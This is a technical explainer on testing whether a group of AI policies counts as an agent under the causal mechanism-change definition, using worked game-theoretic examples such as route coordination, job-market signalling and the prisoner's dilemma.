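# Testing a Group of AI Policies for Agency When Several Equilibria Are Possible

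## The agency test and the games it is applied to

The mechanism-change test is used to decide whether a system is an agent, meaning that it acts as it does because of what its actions bring about. An experimenter changes how the system's actions affect the world, gives the system a chance to take the change into account, and checks whether its policy (how it acts in each situation it can meet) changes in response. A policy change is evidence that the system was acting for the sake of its actions' consequences. The test rests on a definition that Kenton, Kumar and colleagues proposed in *Discovering Agents* (2022) and describe as the first formal causal definition of agents.

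When the agency test is applied to a single system, the changed environment usually has one best policy, and the experimenter checks whether the system moves to it. The test is harder to apply to a group of AI policies that adapt to one another. The best policy for each depends on what the others do, so the same changed environment may allow several stable joint responses, or none. Groups matter for safety because several simple AI systems might inadvertently form a collective agent with capabilities and goals distinct from those of any member. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond, 2026) is motivated by this possibility, and observes that earlier causal definitions of agency cover only individual agents. Extending the test to a group requires tools from causal modelling and game theory.

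### Causal graphs, interventions and mechanisms

A causal graph shows variables as points and the direct causal influence of one variable on another as an arrow. Kenton and colleagues use the example of a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. The mouse chooses to go left or right, and this choice is the variable D. Because the floor is icy, the mouse's new position, X, matches its choice with probability p = 0.75, and otherwise the mouse slips to the opposite side. Cheese is in the right-hand square with probability q = 0.9 and in the left-hand square otherwise. The variable U is 1 if the mouse gets the cheese and 0 otherwise. The graph is D → X → U.

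Each variable has a probability for each of its values given its direct causes. Multiplying these probabilities along the graph gives the probability of any course of events. For example, a mouse that chooses right will end up on the right and find cheese there with probability 0.75 × 0.9 = 0.675.

An intervention is a change someone makes to a variable from outside the system, and a graph is causal if its arrows correctly show the effects of such changes. A hard intervention sets a variable to a value, as when an experimenter picks up the mouse and puts it down on the left. The mouse's position then no longer depends on its choice, but the choice itself is unchanged because it is upstream of position. The chance of finding cheese at that position also stays the same. A soft intervention changes how a variable depends on its causes without fixing its value. For example, gritting the floor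 might raise p from 0.75 to 0.95.

Soft interventions act on mechanisms. A mechanism determines how a variable depends on its direct causes. For X, it is the iciness of the floor, which the number p summarizes; for U, it is the distribution of the cheese, which q summarizes. The mechanism for the mouse's choice is its decision rule, which gives the probabilities of going left or right given the information the mouse has when it decides. Here it has no information, since it cannot see the cheese. An agent's policy consists of its decision rules, one for each decision it makes; the mouse makes only one.

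### What makes the mouse an agent

Kenton and colleagues define an agent as a system that would adopt a different policy if its actions influenced the world differently. Suppose the mouse wants the cheese. Going right gets it with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70, because the mouse can succeed either by keeping its footing when the cheese is on the right or by slipping when the cheese is on the left. Going left gets it with probability 0.30, so the best policy is to go right. If q, the probability that the cheese is on the right, falls from 0.9 to 0.1, the two success probabilities swap and the best policy is to go left. A mouse that learns of the change and switches passes the test.

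The advantage of going right over going left is (2p − 1)(2q − 1), which changes sign when either p or q crosses one half. The experimenter could therefore change the ice instead of moving the cheese. At p = 0.25 the mouse usually ends up on the side it did not choose, so left becomes the better choice even though the cheese has not moved. An unchanged policy counts against agency only if the experimenter's change was big enough to make some other policy better. If q drops from 0.9 to 0.6, for example, the advantage of going right shrinks from 0.4 to 0.1 but stays positive, so a mouse that cares only about cheese still goes right.

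If p or q is exactly one half, both directions are equally good and the mouse might go either way. Kenton and colleagues handle such ties by assuming that agents have a fixed order of preference among decision rules and take the first of those that do equally well. An agent therefore never switches rules without a reason.

The mouse must also be able to find out about the change. For example, the experimenter could move the cheese in every one of a long series of episodes, let the mouse adapt from one episode to the next, and record its decision rule once learning has settled. This is a pre-policy intervention. If the experimenter instead moved the cheese in only one later episode, with no way for the mouse to know, that would be a post-policy intervention, and the experimenter would learn nothing about why the mouse goes where it goes.

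The mouse adapts to the ice only to get the cheese. Kenton, Kumar and colleagues explain in *Discovering when an agent is present in a system* (2022), a shorter account of the same work, that the mouse would stop adapting to the ice if its position no longer affected its chance of getting cheese. They use this in their search procedure to separate an agent's goals from its means.

A rock may happen to be exactly the right size to block a pipe, and it then stops the water as well as a plug cut to fit. But the rock would not change size if someone widened the pipe, so Kenton and colleagues do not count it as an agent. They think this gives their definition an advantage over definitions based only on what a system actually does. In particular, they argue against a 2018 proposal by Laurent Orseau and colleagues, which counts behaviour as agent-like if citing an objective makes its description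 shorter. The rock could pass that test by accident, while a system with a single two-way choice could hardly pass at all, because its behaviour is already too simple to compress.

Defining agents as maximisers leaves a similar gap, because everything, including the rock, maximises a utility that is the same in all circumstances. Jørgensen and colleagues therefore reserve the term "non-trivial agent" for a system that maximises some utility and behaves differently in at least two settings of the other mechanisms. The second condition is close to what the mechanism-change test checks.

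### Training processes and frozen policies

Like the rock, the engineer's plug will not adapt to a wider pipe, but the engineer would have cut a different plug for one. Kenton and colleagues discuss a similar case with a thermostat. If a heater is rewired so that it cools the room, an existing thermostat will operate as before, so it is not an agent. If the designers had known about the rewiring, however, they would probably have built a different thermostat. The thermostat together with the process that created it therefore adapts, and counts as an agent.

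Kenton and colleagues say the same of reinforcement learning, in which a program adjusts a policy by trial and error to collect more reward. Retraining in an altered environment would generally produce a different policy, so the training process is an agent. The resulting policy is usually frozen, so its decision rule would stay the same even if the consequences of its actions changed. The learnt policy is therefore generally not an agent under this definition, however purposeful it looks. Applying the definition can thus require considering how a system was created. They regard this as an insight, since simple agents often owe much of their goal-directedness to whatever made them.

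The words "in general" allow exceptions, and modern language models may well be one. In *Agency from a causal perspective*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues treat adaptation as a matter of degree and timescale: a person can respond to cold weather at once by dressing for it, whereas a species may need many generations to evolve thicker fur. They add that people can teach language models some things in the prompt. If a model with fixed weights reads a message that the cheese has moved and acts on it, the model has adapted in a way that a frozen maze-running policy cannot. Whether its decision rule has changed depends on whether the graph includes the message as an observation. If it does, the rule is the same and only the observation is new. If the message is part of the background, outside the graph's variables, the rule relating the remaining observations to actions has changed.

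This dependence on the choice of variables is quite general. Kenton and colleagues give the example of a blueprint for a thermometer, the thermometer, and the correctness of its readings. When all three are in the graph, the test classifies the blueprint as a decision someone made to get correct readings. Without the blueprint, it classifies the thermometer as that decision instead. Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2024), in *Discovering Agents (Abstract Reprint)*, therefore claim to discover agents only given a set of variables and under certain assumptions. This means that someone testing AI systems should decide in advance whether they are testing a trained policy or the policy together with its training run.

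### Graphs for several agents

With more than one agent, the graph has to show which agent each decision and each utility belongs to. A multi-agent influence diagram (MAID) is a graph of a game with three kinds of variable: chance variables, such as the mouse's position; decision variables, each belonging to an agent; and utility variables, also each belonging to an agent. Each agent tries to maximize the total of its own utility variables. Arrows into a decision show what the agent observes when it decides. Daphne Koller and Brian Milch introduced MAIDs as an efficient way to represent and solve games.

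*Reasoning about Causality in Games* (Hammond, Fox and colleagues, 2023) uses a hiring game that illustrates how to read a game diagram. A worker, who is either hard-working or lazy, decides whether to go to university. A firm's automated hiring system then decides whether to offer the worker a job. Arrows run from temperament to the university decision and from the university decision to the hiring decision. No arrow runs from temperament to the hiring decision, because the system cannot observe temperament. A job is worth 5 to the worker, and going to university lowers the payoff by 1 for a hard worker and by 2 for a lazy one. The firm gains 3 by hiring a hard worker, loses 2 by hiring a lazy one, and loses 1 by turning a hard worker away.

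A MAID specifies probabilities for its chance and utility variables, but the probabilities for its decisions come from the decision rules the agents adopt. The policies of all the agents together form a policy profile. Given a profile, one can calculate the probability of a complete outcome as with the mouse's graph, by multiplying together each variable's probability given its direct causes. The outcome probabilities then determine each agent's expected utility.

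A MAID only has to get these probabilities right. Hammond and colleagues call it a causal game if its arrows also give the effects of interventions, whatever decision rules the agents adopt. They then build a mechanised graph by adding a node for each variable's mechanism, an arrow from each mechanism to the variable it governs, and arrows showing which mechanisms each decision rule responds to. In the mouse's graph, the decision rule has arrows coming in from the iciness and the cheese distribution. Causal modellers ordinarily assume that mechanisms are independent, so that changing one leaves the rest unchanged. Agents violate this assumption because their decision rules respond to other mechanisms, as the arrows between mechanisms show.

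Jørgensen and colleagues draw the mechanised graph for games with two players and two options each. Each player's decision rule responds to that player's own payoffs and to the other player's decision rule. The other player's payoffs matter only through the other player's rule, so they have no direct arrow to the first player's rule. The two decision rules therefore depend on each other in a cycle, and more than one pair of rules may satisfy both dependences.

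### Best responses and Nash equilibrium

Which pairs do satisfy them depends on how the agents choose. The usual assumption is that each plays a best response, meaning a policy that gives it the highest expected utility it can get, given the policies of all the others. A Nash equilibrium is a policy profile in which every agent's policy is a best response to the rest, so that no agent can gain by changing only its own policy. Writing π_i for agent i's policy and π_−i for everyone else's, the condition is that

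EU_i(π_i, π_−i) ≥ EU_i(π′_i, π_−i)

for every agent i and every alternative policy π′_i that agent i could adopt, where EU_i is that agent's expected utility.

The condition does not require a unique equilibrium. If hard-working and lazy workers are equally common, the hiring game has equilibria in which the worker never goes to university and gets the job anyway, others in which the worker always goes, and one in which only hard-working workers sometimes go. The worker's expected utility is 5, 3.5 and 4 respectively. Someone who knows everything about the game and assumes best responses can therefore only list the worker's possible expected utilities. In Hammond and colleagues' formalism, the answer to a causal question about a game is a set, with an answer for each outcome consistent with the agents' assumed rationality. The set may be empty.

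### The two-route game

A smaller game isolates the difficulty. Two policies each choose route A or route B without observing each other's choice. Each receives a payoff of *a* if both choose A, 2 if both choose B, and 0 if they choose different routes. The environment change lowers *a* from 3 to 1.

| Policy 1 | Policy 2 | Payment to each before (a = 3) | Payment to each after (a = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
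| A | A | 3 | 1 |
| B | B | 2 | 2 |
| A | B | 0 | 0 |
| B | A | 0 | 0 |

The payments after the change match those in Jørgensen and colleagues' example of two agents with a shared utility. In the two-route game, however, each policy has its own utility variable, even though the amounts are always equal. This matters because Kenton and colleagues found that their procedure wrongly assigns all the decisions to one agent when two agents share a single utility variable.

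Take the case in which both policies are on A before the change. A policy that moved to B alone would receive 0 instead of 3, so neither has a reason to move. After the change the lone mover would receive 0 instead of 1, which is still a loss. If both are on B, a lone mover gives up 2 for 0, and the value of a does not come into it. Both on A and both on B are therefore Nash equilibria at either value of a. (Letting the policies randomise adds to the list without removing either.)

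The change reverses which of these equilibria has the higher payoff. Both policies choosing A is better by 1 before the change, and both choosing B is better by 1 after it. A single agent controlling both choices would switch from A to B, much as the mouse switches direction. Two separate policies might also switch, or they might stay on A, each playing a best response to the other throughout. They could even start on B and end up on A just after A becomes the worse route, and still be playing best responses. So an experimenter who sees the pair stay on A can't conclude that they lack agency, as rocks do. A move from A to B is also weak evidence of agency, because both routes were equilibria before and after the change and something other than the payoffs may have caused the move.

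In the original formal treatment, Kenton and colleagues recognise that a model with circular dependences among mechanisms can have no solution, one or many, but they assume that there is exactly one under every intervention. Their tie-breaking rule cannot select a single solution here, because it applies only when an agent finds two decision rules equally good. At these equilibria neither policy does: with the other on A, route A is strictly better, and with the other on B, route B is. Their search procedure varies the payments while holding the other policy's decision rule fixed, which establishes how each policy would respond alone but not what happens when both are free to adapt.

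For the mouse, the experimenter compares the single best rule before the change with the single best rule after it. The two policies instead have a set of equilibria before the change and a set after it, and each set includes the equilibrium where both play A and the one where both play B. This leaves open what has to differ between before and after for the group to count as having responded to the change.

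## Stating the change and who learns of it

Before running a mechanism-change test on a group, a tester has to decide which mechanism to change and which policies will get a chance to adapt. In the two-route game, "lower the payment for A from 3 to 1" specifies the change but not which policies can respond to it. If both policies learn of the new payment before they settle on a route, they are playing a new game. If neither does, they keep playing the old one and earn less.

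### Changes before and after policies are settled

Hammond and colleagues distinguish the two kinds of intervention by which nodes they act on in the mechanised graph. A pre-policy intervention acts on a mechanism node, and the arrows from that node to decision rules let agents take the change into account. A post-policy intervention acts on an object-level node, one of the game's original variables, such as a choice or a payment. No arrow runs from an object-level node back to a mechanism, so every decision rule stays the same, even if it is no longer a best response. To predict the result, one makes a pre-policy change before solving the game and a post-policy change after solving it.

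Hammond and colleagues point out that pre-policy and post-policy interventions differ in what agents know when they decide, although the names suggest a difference in timing. An engineer could lower the payment for A a week before the policies choose their routes, and the intervention would still be post-policy if nothing revealed it to them. The formalism also assumes that all agents know the game's probabilities and payoffs, so a change to a mechanism node counts as known to everyone. In an experiment, the tester has to make this true by announcing the change or leaving it in place long enough for the policies to learn it.

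Only a pre-policy intervention can test adaptation. A post-policy intervention holds decision rules fixed by definition, so neither a rock nor a perfect maximiser would change its policy. It is still useful as a control. In the post-policy run, the mouse can't know that its cheese has moved, so it keeps going right and its success rate drops from 0.70 to 0.30. In the pre-policy run, it can learn of the move, so it switches sides and its success rate is 0.70 again. A tester who recorded only the success rates from the pre-policy run would see 0.70 before and after the change and might conclude that the change had done nothing. The control shows that the change mattered, and the difference between 0.30 and 0.70 measures what adaptation contributed.

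In the two-route game, the control likewise separates the loss that the new payment causes (from 3 to 1) from the gain that a joint move to B brings (from 1 to 2).

A control can also help detect leaks. If the policies start choosing differently in a run where the change was supposed to be hidden from them, either they have found out about it or something else in the set-up has shifted. The tester should find out which before trusting the main run.

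### The job-market game

The hiring game, which is based on Michael Spence's 1973 model of job-market signalling, shows how much can depend on what one agent knows. As before, hard-working and lazy workers are equally common, a job is worth 5 to the worker, and going to university lowers a hard worker's payoff by 1 and a lazy worker's by 2. With the firm's payoffs given earlier, its expected payoff from hiring an applicant who is hard-working with probability m is 3m − 2(1 − m) = 5m − 2, and its expected payoff from rejecting them is −m, so it prefers to hire whenever m is above one third. It will therefore hire an applicant it knows nothing about, since m is then one half.

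In full, the three families of equilibria are:

- The worker never goes to university. The firm hires non-graduates, and would hire a graduate with some probability q. No graduate ever turns up, so q can be anything from 0 to 1 at no cost to the firm. The worker's expected utility is 5.
- Lazy workers never go, and hard workers go half the time. The firm hires every graduate and four fifths of non-graduates. A hard worker then gets 5 − 1 = 4 by going and 0.8 × 5 = 4 by staying away, while a third of non-graduates are hard-working, which makes the firm indifferent about hiring them. The worker's expected utility is 4.
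- The worker always goes. The firm hires every graduate, and would hire a non-graduate with some probability r of at most 0.6. (If r were higher, a lazy worker would do better to skip university, since 5r would exceed 3.) The worker gets 4 if hard-working and 3 if lazy, or 3.5 on average.

Suppose someone forces the worker to go to university, and the firm's hiring system sets its rule without this information. Hard-working and lazy workers both go, so university reduces the worker's payoff by 1.5 on average. In the second and third families the firm hires every graduate, and the worker gets 5 − 1.5 = 3.5. In the first family the firm hires a graduate with probability q, and the worker gets 5q − 1.5.

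Hammond and colleagues give the answer to this query as a set of two numbers, −1.5 and 3.5, which are the values at q = 0 and q = 1. By their definition, however, the answer contains a value for every equilibrium, and there is an equilibrium for every q in between. At q = 0.5, for example, the worker gets 1. The answer is therefore the whole interval from −1.5 to 3.5.

If the firm knows beforehand that every worker will be sent to university, it expects only graduates, half of them hard-working, and hires them all. The worker gets 3.5 regardless of which equilibrium they were in before. Hammond and colleagues do not work out this version, but it follows from their payoffs. The interval shrinks to one number because the intervention fixes the worker's decision rule. The worker no longer responds to the firm's strategy, so the firm faces an ordinary one-agent problem.

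They do work out a lottery that sends each worker to university with probability one half, whatever the worker's temperament, and that the firm knows about in advance. A degree then says nothing about the person who holds it, so the firm hires everyone. The worker gets the job for certain and pays the average cost of 1.5 half the time, which comes to 5 − 0.75 = 4.25. The same arithmetic covers a lottery that the firm does not know about:

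| What the firm knows, and the equilibrium before | Forced university | University by lottery |
|---|---|---|
| Unaware; worker never went | −1.5 to 3.5 | 1.75 to 4.25 |
| Unaware; hard workers went half the time | 3.5 | 3.75 |
| Unaware; worker always went | 3.5 | 1.75 to 3.25 |
| Knew in advance | 3.5 | 4.25 |

A tester could not get these answers by searching old records for workers who went to university. Expected utility among those workers is 4 or 3.5, because in the second family only hard-working workers went, and in the first family nobody did. There would be no records for the lottery, because the worker does not behave that way in any equilibrium of the original game.

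These interventions can test only the firm, because the experimenter has overwritten the worker's policy, and they may fail to test even the firm. If the worker always went to university before the change, the firm was already hiring every graduate, so learning that university is now compulsory gives it no reason to act differently.

A change to the environment leaves both policies free, and several answers can then survive even when everyone knows. Mishra, Fox and Wooldridge (2024), in *Characterising Interventions in Causal Games*, move the hiring game to a town where everyone is hard-working, and let both sides know it. Every worker now gets the job in every equilibrium. But the worker may still go to university, if the firm would be likely enough to turn away a non-graduate, and then gets 4 instead of the 5 available to a worker who never goes. (The paper attaches these two figures the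 other way round, but university costs a hard worker 1.)

### Changes that only some agents can see

A change may be known to every agent, to none, or to only some. Earlier work on causal games left out the last case. Mishra and colleagues call an intervention visible to an agent if the agent has a chance to adapt its policy to it, and they allow each agent to see a different subset of the interventions. In the hiring game, the worker might have another job offer that the firm doesn't know about, while the firm has new hiring quotas that it hasn't disclosed to the worker.

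They build every intervention out of four primitive ones:

1. Fixing an object-level variable replaces the probabilities of its values, and can also change which variables it depends on. Forcing the worker to go to university is an example. So is letting policy 2 see policy 1's route before choosing its own.
2. Fixing a mechanism variable gives an environment variable new parameters, as when the payment for A falls. For a decision, it replaces the rationality relation, which specifies the decision rules that the agent might adopt.
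3. Adding an object-level variable could mean introducing a traffic signal that both policies observe.
4. Removing an object-level variable could mean taking the signal away again.

Mishra and colleagues prove that this list is sound and complete. Soundness means that each item is a causal intervention, in that it turns the set of outcome distributions the agents' rationality allows into another such set. Completeness means that every intervention can be built from items on the list. To prove completeness, they add all the variables of the altered game, delete all the variables of the original, and attach the right rationality relation to each decision. A tester can therefore describe any change in these terms, though the description may not be short. Changes that leave most of the game alone have shorter descriptions.

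To handle visibility, they arrange the primitive interventions in an ordered series of batches, so that each agent sees the game as it stands after some batch. The order matters because forcing a policy onto A and then onto B gives a different result from the reverse. A later batch can undo an earlier one, which covers agents with a false picture of the game. To find the outcome, one solves the game at each stage and fixes the policies of agents who will see nothing further. The published algorithm picks one equilibrium at random whenever there are several, so a single run returns one possible answer. Finding all the possible answers requires going through the equilibria systematically, which is feasible only for small games.

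A tester could easily misread the result of this procedure in the two-route game. Suppose both policies are on A and only policy 2 learns that the payment for A has dropped to 1. Policy 1's choice stays fixed at A, and policy 2 would get 0 by moving to B alone, so it stays. A joint move to B is possible only if both policies know about the drop. The tester will therefore see no movement even if policy 2 is an excellent maximiser, and so learns nothing about it. To test policy 2 this way, the tester would have to lower the payment for A below 0, because moving alone would then be the better choice.

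This reasoning assumes that policy 2 knows that policy 1 has not heard the news. Mishra and colleagues give an example in which the informed player lacks this knowledge. In their version of the prisoner's dilemma, Alice and Bob each get −1 if both cooperate and −2 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 0 and the cooperator −5. The designer raises the payoff for mutual cooperation to 0 each and tells only Alice. In the game as she now sees it, mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both equilibria, so she might play either. Bob sees the original game and defects. If Alice chooses each option half the time, their expected total is −4.5, the average of −5 and −4. Their total was −4 before the change, so the reward makes the pair worse off.

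But Alice cooperates only because she plays as if Bob had also seen the new payoffs. If she knew that he had not, she would expect him to defect, and would defect herself to get −2 instead of −5. When testing a group of AI policies, the tester should therefore specify what information each policy has about the change and about the other policies' information.

### Commitment

An agent can sometimes gain by binding itself to a policy in advance and letting the others find out. Mishra and colleagues treat such a commitment as an intervention on the agent's decision rule, and use a game in which a leader chooses Top or Bottom and a follower chooses Left or Right:

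| Leader's choice | Follower chooses Left | Follower chooses Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | leader 2, follower 1 | leader 4, follower 0 |
| Bottom | leader 1, follower 0 | leader 3, follower 2 |

Top is better for the leader whatever the follower does. The follower's best response to Top is Left, so the only equilibrium gives the leader 2. If the leader visibly commits to Bottom, the follower switches to Right and the leader gets 3. If the leader instead commits to tossing a fair coin, Right is worth 1 to the follower on average and Left only 0.5, so the follower still plays Right and the leader averages 3.5. The leader does best by committing to play Top two thirds of the time. The follower is then indifferent between Left and Right, and if it breaks the tie in the leader's favour by playing Right, the leader averages about 3.67.

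If the follower does not learn of the commitment to Bottom, it goes on playing Left and the leader gets 1. (Mishra and colleagues give 2 here, the payoff in the original equilibrium, but their payoffs for Bottom against Left give 1.) The same intervention on the leader therefore raises the leader's payoff by 1 when the follower knows about it and lowers it by 1 when the follower doesn't. The follower's switch from Left to Right is the useful observation for the mechanism-change test. The leader's behaviour isn't evidence about the leader, because the experimenter set it.

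### Retrained, in-context and frozen policies

An AI policy can learn of a change in more than one way. Suppose three policies repeatedly choose between routes A and B, and each is rewarded only if all three choose the same one. Engineers retrain policy 1 every night on the day's episodes. Policy 2 is a language model with fixed weights, but the choices and rewards from earlier rounds in an episode stay in its context window, the text it can draw on when choosing. Policy 3 has fixed weights and no memory.

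Which policies can adapt depends on how long the change lasts. If the payment for A falls for only the last round of an episode, and the engineers leave that episode out of the training data, the change is post-policy for all three. If it lasts for a whole episode, policy 2 can see it partway through. If it lasts for weeks and goes into the training data, policy 1 can adapt as well, but policy 3 never can. If policy 3 always chooses A, A is the only route on which anyone can be paid, and neither of the others gains by leaving it. The group will probably stay on A even though two of its members respond to their environment.

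Hiding a change from a policy like policy 2 is difficult. In *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models*, Singh, Radhakrishna and Gulwani (2025) had language models play a repeated prisoner's dilemma with the full history in the prompt, and changed the opponent's strategy midway without telling them. The best-performing model took 3.7 rounds on average to recover. To keep a change hidden from such a model, the tester has to make the control run very short or clear the model's context between rounds.

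A tester may not need to announce the change. *Reasonably reasoning AI agents can avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* (2026) shows that, under certain conditions, reasoning language models in an infinitely repeated game will eventually behave as in a Nash equilibrium along the path that play actually takes. The analysis extends to agents that are never told the payoffs and see only their own noisy payments. This could take a long time, however, and a tester who stops early may mistake a policy that is still learning for one that can't learn.

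*Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues, 2026) includes all three kinds of policy. The researchers trained sequence models, networks that choose each action from the whole episode so far, to play a prisoner's dilemma of 100 rounds. Each model played half its episodes against another learning model and half against fixed strategies that looked only at the previous round. Another model, trained only against the fixed strategies, learnt to work out which one it was facing and move to a best response within the episode. The researchers then froze this model's weights and trained a new model against it. The frozen model still adapted within each episode, and the new one learnt to exploit this by steering it into cooperating on unfair terms. A test plan should therefore say whether the weights, the context or both are fixed, because "frozen"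 alone is too vague.

What the policies were told about each other also changed the result. With the mixed set of opponents, the learning models came to cooperate. When Weis and colleagues told them at the start of each episode who their opponent was, they ended up defecting against each other, although the payoffs were the same. If a tester changes both the payoffs and what the policies are told about their partners, perhaps by rewriting a prompt, any shift in behaviour could come from either change.

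News given to one policy can also reach the others through its behaviour. In *A Principle of Targeted Intervention for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained teams to play Hanabi, a cooperative card game with many distinct equilibria. They gave one player an extra reward for following a convention that human players use, and left the others' rewards alone. The team settled into the convention, which teams trained in the standard way failed to do. When every player got the guidance, teams did about as well at the game but often missed the convention. The informed policy in the two-route game had no reason to move first, since its partner was fixed on A. In Hanabi, the targeted player had its own reward for moving, and its teammates were still learning and could follow. A change aimed at one policy may therefore change all the policies that are still adapting,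 so the tester can't treat the others as an untouched comparison group.

An adequate statement of the change for the three policies above might read as follows. The payment for A falls from 3 to 1 in every episode for four weeks, and the nightly training of policy 1 includes those episodes. Policy 2 receives its payments in context but no announcement of the change, and it starts each episode with an empty context. Policy 3 keeps its current weights. No policy receives any new information about the others. In the control, the payment falls only in the last round of a few episodes, and the engineers exclude those episodes from training.

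## Tracing which policies depend on which

Stating the change makes clear who can learn that the payment for A has fallen, but not whose decision rule could change as a result. A policy might respond because its own payments have changed, or only because a partner is behaving differently. The arrows between mechanisms in the mechanised graph show these dependences, and a tester can work out most of them from the game's graph before running anything.

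### Open and closed paths

The method rests on d-separation, which is a way of reading from a causal graph whether information about one variable can be informative about another. A path is any route along the arrows between two variables, in whichever direction the arrows point, that visits no variable twice. Whether a path is open depends on which variables have known values. There are three patterns to check along it:

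- **Chain.** The mouse's choice affects its position, which affects whether it gets the cheese. Someone who already knows the position learns nothing more about the cheese from the choice, so knowing the middle variable closes the path.
- **Fork.** A worker's temperament affects both the university decision and the firm's payoff. A degree is informative about the payoff because it is informative about temperament. Knowing the temperament closes this path too.
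- **Collider.** The routes of policy 1 and policy 2 both affect the payment. The policies choose separately, so one route gives no information about the other. But if policy 1 took A and the payment was 0, policy 2 must have taken B. A collider is closed until someone knows its value, or the value of something downstream of it.

A path is open if no variable on it closes it. Two variables are d-separated if no open path connects them, and they are then independent for every choice of probabilities on the graph. If an open path connects two variables, they are dependent for at least some choice of probabilities.

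### The dummy-parent test

Koller and Milch (2001), in *Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams for Representing and Solving Games*, used this idea to find which other decision rules an agent needs to know when it optimises one of its own. Suppose an agent observes *o* when it makes decision D. Its best choice is the *d* that maximises

E[U_D | d, o],

where U_D is the total of the agent's utility variables that lie downstream of D. (The agent can ignore its other utility variables, since D has no effect on them.) The mechanism of some other variable V can matter here only if changing it can change the distribution of U_D given *d* and *o*. The test for this is called s-reachability:

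1. Add a dummy parent to V, meaning a new variable with a single arrow into V. Its values stand for the different mechanisms V could have.
2. Treat D, and everything the agent observes at D, as known.
3. Look for an open path from the dummy to any of the agent's utility variables downstream of D. If there is one, V is s-reachable from D, and V's mechanism can matter to the decision rule at D.

In the hiring game, we test the firm's decision by attaching the dummy to the worker's university decision. One path runs from the dummy to the university decision, then through temperament to the firm's payoff. The university decision is a collider on this path, and the path is open because the firm observes it. To know what a degree indicates about temperament, the firm must know which workers get one. To test the worker's decision, we attach the dummy to the hiring decision. The path from there to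 the worker's payoff is open because the worker chooses before seeing the hiring decision. Each side's policy is therefore relevant to the other's.

Hammond and colleagues also consider a different job, where the firm's profit depends on whether the worker studied and not on the worker's temperament. This removes the arrow from temperament to the firm's payoff, which breaks the only open path. The firm can now choose its rule without knowing the worker's rule, even though the order of moves and what each side observes have not changed.

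Koller and Milch prove that the test is sound and complete. Soundness means that if a decision is not s-reachable from D, its rule makes no difference to the best choices at D, whatever the game's probabilities and payoffs. Completeness means that if a decision is s-reachable from D, its rule matters in at least one game with the same graph. It may not matter in the game being tested, because that game's probabilities and payoffs can cancel out the influence. No test that uses only the graph could do better. Koller and Milch also show that if no single rule in a set matters to D, changing all of them together doesn't matter either, so a tester can check policies one at a time.

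They stated these results for decision rules. To trace a change in the environment, a tester needs the same test for chance and utility variables, which *Equilibrium Refinements for Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams* (Hammond, Fox and colleagues, 2021) provides. The extension is small because the original completeness proof, as Kenton and colleagues point out, doesn't depend on the second variable being a decision.

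Both position and cheese are s-reachable for the mouse, so it can respond to the ice as well as to the cheese. The mouse also illustrates the limit on completeness. If the cheese is equally likely to be on either side, the ice doesn't affect the mouse's best choice, but the graph is the same, so the test result is still that the ice can matter.

The relevance graph collects these results. It has a node for each mechanism and an arrow from each mechanism to every decision rule it matters to. *On Imperfect Recall in Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams* (2023) likewise uses s-reachability to decide which arrows between mechanisms belong in the mechanised graph. In Koller and Milch's 2001 paper and the 2021 paper by Hammond and colleagues, the arrows point the other way, from each decision to the decisions it relies on.

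### The two-route game with and without observation

In the two-route game, each policy's payment depends on both routes, and neither policy observes the other's choice. We can test whether policy 2's rule matters to policy 1 by attaching the dummy to policy 2's route. The path from the dummy to policy 1's payment is open because policy 1 does not observe policy 2's route. The same holds with the policies swapped, so the two rules have arrows to each other in the relevance graph, forming a cycle.

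The test also confirms that a policy's own payment mechanism has an arrow to its rule. The partner's payment mechanism has no such arrow, because a dummy attached to the partner's payment leads only to an unobserved collider, which blocks the path.

If policy 2 sees policy 1's route before choosing, policy 1 still depends on policy 2's rule, because it has to predict what policy 2 will do. But policy 2 no longer depends on policy 1's rule, so the cycle is gone. A dummy attached to policy 1's route can reach policy 2's payment only through that route, and this path is closed because policy 2 knows the route. Policy 2 can work out its best choice from the route it sees, without knowing how policy 1 chose it.

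The arrows into a decision rule depend on what one assumes about how agents choose. Mishra and colleagues note that a rationality relation may allow several rules in response to the same mechanisms. Hammond and colleagues therefore count a mechanism as relevant if changing it alone can change the set of rules that the agent might adopt. To find the arrows, one lists the probabilities needed to work out that set and checks which mechanisms can alter them.

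If the agent must choose well in every situation it could face, the list contains only the distribution of U_D given *d* and *o*, and the result is s-reachability. If the agent only has to play a best response, the list also contains the probability of each observation *o*. Under best-response reachability, V's mechanism therefore also counts if its dummy has an open path to anything the agent observes at D, with nothing treated as known.

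Policy 2 observes policy 1's route, so policy 1's rule counts as something policy 2 depends on. Suppose policy 1 always takes A, and policy 2's rule is to take A whatever it sees. This is a best response because policy 2 never has to use its instruction for what to do after B. If policy 1 starts taking B, the same rule earns 0 and is no longer a best response. Policy 1's rule therefore affects which of policy 2's rules are best responses, but only by determining which instructions get used. If policy 2 must choose well after either route, "always take A" is ruled out whatever policy 1 does, and policy 1's rule no longer affects which of policy 2's rules are allowed.

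The definition of relevance behind s-reachability allows for unused instructions explicitly. When a rule stops being optimal, this counts as relevance only if no rewriting of the instructions that were unused before the change would have made it optimal afterwards. "Always take A" can be saved by rewriting its unused instruction for B, so policy 1's rule is not relevant to policy 2's. (Both papers by Hammond and colleagues print this clause with reference to the instructions unused after the change. Read literally, it would make policy 1's rule relevant here and contradict the graphical test.)

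The wider criterion, best-response reachability, also adds arrows from the environment. In the hiring game, the proportion of hard-working applicants is not s-reachable from the worker's decision, because each worker already knows their own temperament. It is best-response reachable, because if there were no hard-working applicants, any instruction for them would be equally good.

### What a cycle implies

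If the relevance graph has no cycle among decision rules, we can solve the game by backward induction. We start with a decision that relies on no other rule, find its best rule, and treat that rule as fixed. We then repeatedly solve a decision that relies only on rules already found, until none is left. In Koller and Milch's example, Alice may poison a tree that blocks her view, her neighbour Bob may call a tree doctor if he sees that the tree is sick, and Alice then decides whether to build a patio. Bob cannot tell whether Alice poisoned the tree, but he only needs to know that it is sick, so we can solve his decision first, then the patio, then the poisoning.

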